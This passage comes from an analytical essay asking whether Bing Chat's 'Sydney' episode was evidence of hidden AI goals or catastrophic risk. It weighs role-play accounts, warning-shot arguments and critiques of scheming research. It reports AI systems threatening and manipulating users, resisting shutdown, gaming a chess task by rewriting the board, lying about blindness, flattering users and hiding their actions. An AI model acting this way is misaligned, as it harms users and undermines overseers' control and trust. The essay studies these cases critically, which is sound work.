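Stuart Russell's idea of a goal-seeking "mode" would explain why Sydney kept returning to love when Roose changed the subject.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain the same behaviour without attributing any goal to the model. Like McGregor, they compare a chatbot to an improvising actor, and they stress that its training text supplies a huge stock of characters. Rejected lovers are common in fiction, and so are rogue AI systems that attack people to protect themselves. A user can lead a chatbot into either part without meaning to. Shanahan and colleagues warn against treating a chatbot's threats as signs of its real nature, because they think it is "role-play all the way down", with no underlying character that has an agenda of its own.

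"Role play with large language models" argues that a chatbot does not settle on a character at the start and then hide it. The paper illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. If a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then questions it, the answers will be consistent. But if the person asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never chosen one.

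Russell's account is closer to this than it first appears. He wrote that a model's acquired goals need not be consistent, so it might persuade one person that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, depending on the conversation. A "mode" that appears in one chat and vanishes in the next is a very weak kind of aim. It was also out in the open, since Sydney announced its love in plain English and repeated it for pages.

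The love messages may even count against the most worrying version of the claim. The capable system in Shah and colleagues' thought experiment would hide its unintended goal, so it would have been unlikely to tell a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Suppose, for illustration, that a system of that kind had a 0.2 probability of sending such messages and one without hidden aims had a 0.6 probability. The likelihood ratio is then one third, and a reader who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Sydney was hiding such a goal should lower that estimate to just under 4 per cent.

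Critics of Hubinger's list debated the same point using the example of a death threat. One wrote that a model can output a sentence about planning to kill someone without any computation that represents that person or a way to kill them. Another participant replied that people who are not planning a murder very rarely say that they are, so the statement must be strong evidence. Someone else pointed out that actors who play villains often say it.

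When a person in ordinary life makes a threat like Sydney's, it is strong evidence of danger, because harmless people seldom make such threats. A language model has learned from novels and film scripts as well as ordinary conversation, and it writes threats in many situations where no harm follows. How much Sydney's threats prove depends on whether one compares them with threats made in ordinary life or with lines spoken by an actor.

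Another participant thought it very unlikely that Bing Chat's threats reflected any threatening intent, but still thought it overconfident to say they were no evidence of it at all. Nobody had a principled way to tell a hallucination from something more like planning.

One user proposed a test that could have helped show whether there was an aim behind Bing Chat's hostile language. A tester would tell Bing Chat that reading a certain actor's name would cause them serious harm, then provoke it and see whether it used the name. Another user tried this in about five conversations. In most of them, Bing Chat's replies became annoyed, and sometimes angry, and it ended the conversation. It never wrote the name. Five conversations are weak evidence, and Microsoft had apparently just given the chatbot the ability to end conversations, which may have cut some of them short. But the test was well designed,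 because it looked for a harmful act that would follow from an aim to harm the user but not from hostile language alone.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines two ways of looking for goals, observing a model's behaviour and inspecting its internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If this is right, more transcripts could not settle whether Sydney "really" wanted Roose. People could still ask the more practical question of whether a model pursues the same end in many different conversations and finds ways around obstacles, but there is no evidence that Sydney did.

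Later AI systems may act against their operators' intentions more often than Sydney did. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) reports that agents built on language models often pursue goals that differ from what their operators intended. Those agents are better evidence than Sydney that AI systems can be misaligned, and people who believe this should base their belief on them.

### From a chatbot to a catastrophe

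Neither Karnofsky nor 80,000 Hours thought that Bing Chat itself could cause a catastrophe. A person who began to worry about catastrophe because of Sydney needed an argument connecting the chatbot to that risk, and most such arguments have several steps.

Suppose a catastrophe requires companies to release powerful systems before they are ready, and those systems to be capable of irreparable harm. A reader might give the first a probability of 70 per cent and the second 10 per cent. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 7 per cent. If Sydney convinces the reader that companies are even more careless, and the first figure rises to 90 per cent, the probability of both rises to 9 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why strong evidence about company conduct may hardly change a belief about catastrophe. Most of the doubt is about what future systems will be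 able to do, and Sydney provided no evidence about that.

80,000 Hours argued that a system that truly has a goal will also tend to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation and gaining power. The article's author was most concerned about power. He did not think Bing Chat's threats were an example of the danger, because he did not think it had goals in this sense.

That conclusion is reasonable, but a system may not need goals of its own to do damage. Shanahan and colleagues admit that once a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". A participant in the discussion of Hubinger's list pointed out that some robots already worked by having a language model write a plan in words, which a separate system turned into movements. If the model wrote that the next step was to kill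 someone, the participant argued, it would not matter much whether it was playing a part. Karnofsky added that acting out a story could be dangerous too. So someone who rejects the claim about hidden aims can still worry about catastrophe without contradicting themselves.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, thinks the public reaction was a panic. In her review of 2023 for Techdirt, she called Roose's column a turning point. Until then, news stories about AI had mostly covered copyright and cheating in schools. Afterwards, she argued, news organisations competed to print the most alarming headline, and by June the cover of TIME read "The End of Humanity". She quoted Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who said that a company would normally just fix a fault in its user interface and apologise to the customer, but the story about this one had become one of the most-read in the history of the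 New York Times.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) made the charge at greater length. It listed signs of what it called a technopanic, including talk of the end times, constant references to films like *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of their drawbacks. It warned that frightened politicians could pass rules that prevented useful inventions, but added that calling a reaction a technopanic does not mean the technology is harmless.

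This concession limits what the charge can prove, because it is about persuasive effect, and people can panic about real dangers as well as imaginary ones. The charge is fair against anyone who concluded from Roose's transcript that extinction was near, since the transcript does not support that, but it does not rebut the conclusion that Microsoft had been careless.

Weiss-Blatt also pointed out that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. This spending helps explain why so many people were ready with a warning when reporters called. But it also shows that the worry was well established before Roose's column, and the funders' motives do not make the warnings false. She offered no way to separate the column's influence from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

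### Products and research agents

Sydney was a product, and the boat in CoastRunners was not. Whether this should give Sydney more weight depends on the claim.

Products are the only direct evidence for claims about how companies behave. OpenAI's blog post about its boat-racing agent is not evidence of whether Microsoft would rush a launch. Products also have far more users than any laboratory can recruit, and some of them write things no tester would have thought of.

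Research agents are usually better evidence than Sydney for claims about causes. OpenAI knew exactly what reward it had given the boat-racing agent and could watch the agent earn it. Outsiders do not know what Sydney's training rewarded, or whether it used rewards at all, so the boat-racing agent is better evidence about whether training exploits a badly chosen objective.

The claim about hidden aims should also be easier to test in a laboratory, where researchers can change one thing at a time and count the results, though they have not always done this well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

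Anecdotes had impressed the ape researchers. A chimpanzee named Washoe, for instance, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who was raising a chimpanzee named Nim, recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. After he published this, funding for the research collapsed.

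Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in work on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, and contrived scenarios in which a model had hardly any option except the harmful one. One famous anecdote is that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat it seldom add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot check what hints the model received.

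By this standard, Roose's conversation is better documented than a well-known laboratory result. Readers can see each of his prompts, including those that introduced the shadow self, and judge how far he acted like Nim's trainers. But his transcript doesn't show how often Sydney behaved this way, and no figure for that exists. By contrast, in one of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong program, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent.

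Summerfield and colleagues also suggest retelling an alarming experiment with a harmless cover story. Researchers sometimes give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and report that it resisted shutdown. If similarly conflicting instructions made a model waver between recommending two desserts, it would be doing much the same thing, but nobody would be frightened.

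If Bing Chat had kept returning to stamp collecting after Roose asked it to stop, that would have been just as good evidence that it could not drop a subject, but almost nobody would have read about it. Sydney's romance and threats were harmful because they could upset or mislead a vulnerable user, but they added very little evidence that the chatbot had hidden aims.

### Is a warning shot something people observe?

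Leahy called Sydney a warning shot. Branwen argued in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) that nobody can observe a warning shot, because the term is a conclusion about an event and not a description of it. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person can see a sign of disaster where another sees a minor bug that the company soon fixed. Branwen thought that when people say they are waiting for a warning shot, they mean in practice that they will believe in the risk when something makes them believe in it.

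He gave several reasons to expect people to miss the signs:

- An early attempt by an AI system to manipulate someone will look clumsy, and may even be endearing, like a small child's threat to kill a parent. Adults laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow out of it. Nobody knows this about AI systems.
- A near miss fits two opposite conclusions. Some people see the close calls of the Cold War as proof of great danger, and others point out that no nuclear war took place.
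- Before many industrial accidents, workers notice faults, nothing happens, and everyone gets used to them.
- Developers patch each fault as it appears, and users turn the episode into a joke. Sydney soon had fans who wrote songs about it and demanded its return.

The term's definition supports him. The EA Forum's reference entry *Warning shot* reserves it for a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Sydney does not meet that definition. The entry also mentions a looser term, "warning sign", for any event that increases concern, which could include a persuasive book. Both definitions depend on how people react, so examining an event alone can't show whether it meets either one.

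Grace (2021) discusses a related term in Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI. As she reads him, a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Sydney may have worked a little like this by giving journalists and politicians an excuse to raise a subject that had sounded like science fiction. Here too, the persuasive effect would have been the same if the transcripts had proved nothing.

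But Branwen's argument does not rule out small failures as evidence. The circularity disappears if people say in advance what they expect to see. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, members of an online forum tried to do this. One proposed that a warning shot should convince half of all sceptics. Another thought this far too strict, since even COVID-19 might not convince half of those sceptical about the risk of worse pandemics. The second writer expected smaller failures that looked like malice: AI employees would embezzle money, AI soldiers would desert, and AI assistants would "threaten and manipulate their users".

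About three years after the forecast, Bing Chat threatened its users. A forecast deserves more credit than an interpretation made afterwards, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the event. But this one deserves only limited credit, because it covered many possible failures and gave no date, and someone who expected only careless engineering might also have predicted rude chatbots. The same writer expected such events to convince most people that there was a serious problem, and Sydney did not.

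### The costs of persuading people with Sydney

Sydney holds people's attention, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous might be tempted to use it even for claims it does not support. Doing so has at least two drawbacks.

One risk of being persuaded by Sydney is false reassurance later. Karnofsky expected Bing Chat to become less strange, and warned that fixing it might not be enough and could make people feel safer than they were. Someone who came to fear AI because a chatbot threatened people has an obvious reason to stop being afraid once the threats stop. In February 2023, one commenter imagined future listeners answering a warning about misaligned AI by saying that they remembered the trouble with Bing and that Microsoft had dealt with it.

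A successful fix is good evidence that developers can correct that particular behaviour. But if the threats were only weak evidence that the chatbot had hidden aims, their disappearance is also only weak evidence that it has none, because a chatbot is about as likely to be polite whether or not it has aims that its developers did not choose.

The forum member who had predicted threatening assistants also expected developers to gradually remove all the failures they could see, which might leave only the failures of systems that waited before misbehaving. In that case, a long period without visible failures would be little evidence that systems were safe, and people would have to decide how far to generalise from the earlier failures.

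Sensational coverage can also damage the credibility of later warnings. In the April 2023 Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt mocked a tabloid headline about an attack by a "psycho chatbot" and complained that respected newspapers had started to write in the same way. A reader who believes such a headline and then learns how much of the conversation Roose had prompted may discount the next warning, even if it is a better one.

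If campaigners publicise every alarming transcript, whether or not it proves anything, it would be sensible to give their warnings less weight. They would be about as likely to issue a warning if there were no danger, so the warning would be only weak evidence of one.

Weiss-Blatt believes that this has already happened. Techdirt's *2024* argues that the panic peaked and then fell, and cites the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, as cautionary tales. It is difficult to test whether exaggeration caused the backlash, because AI companies would have had commercial reasons to oppose both measures even if newspapers had been restrained. Judging by how strongly officials reacted to the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, any loss of credibility did not last.

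Some campaigners reject the strategy of counting on small disasters to make everyone see that the AI safety movement was right. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues against wishing for disasters, since the point is to prevent them, and doubts that people would automatically draw the right lesson from one.

### Correct beliefs and poor reasons

A belief can be correct even if a person has poor reasons for it. Suppose burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm on the same night that the wiring behind the cooker begins to smoulder. The household runs outside, correctly believing that the house is on fire. But they believe it only because of the toast, so when somebody finds the toast, they conclude there is no fire and go back in.

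Something similar could happen to a person who came to believe in the dangers of AI because Sydney wrote that it wanted to be alive. Even if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, that sentence was a poor reason to think so. Bing Chat wrote it at Roose's request and introduced it with an "if". When the person learns this, they may drop the belief along with the reason, even though there were better reasons to hold it.

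Poor reasons also lead people to look for the wrong warning signs. Someone who learned from Sydney that a misaligned system makes threats might feel safe with a system that is always pleasant. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was dangerous because it was too agreeable, and OpenAI's agents in 2026 tried to hide what they were doing.

It would be too harsh, though, to judge people in February 2023 by what came out later, such as that Bing Chat was running on an early GPT-4 and that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft to slow down. They knew that one of the largest software companies in the world had launched a chatbot that insulted and threatened people, and that the company seemed surprised. This was a good reason to conclude that Microsoft did not fully understand its own product, and that conclusion did not depend on whether the chatbot had feelings.

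Others may have started with a poor reason and later found better ones. A reader who was frightened by Roose's column, and then studied how reward training goes wrong or how companies test their models, can now justify a belief that the column alone could not.
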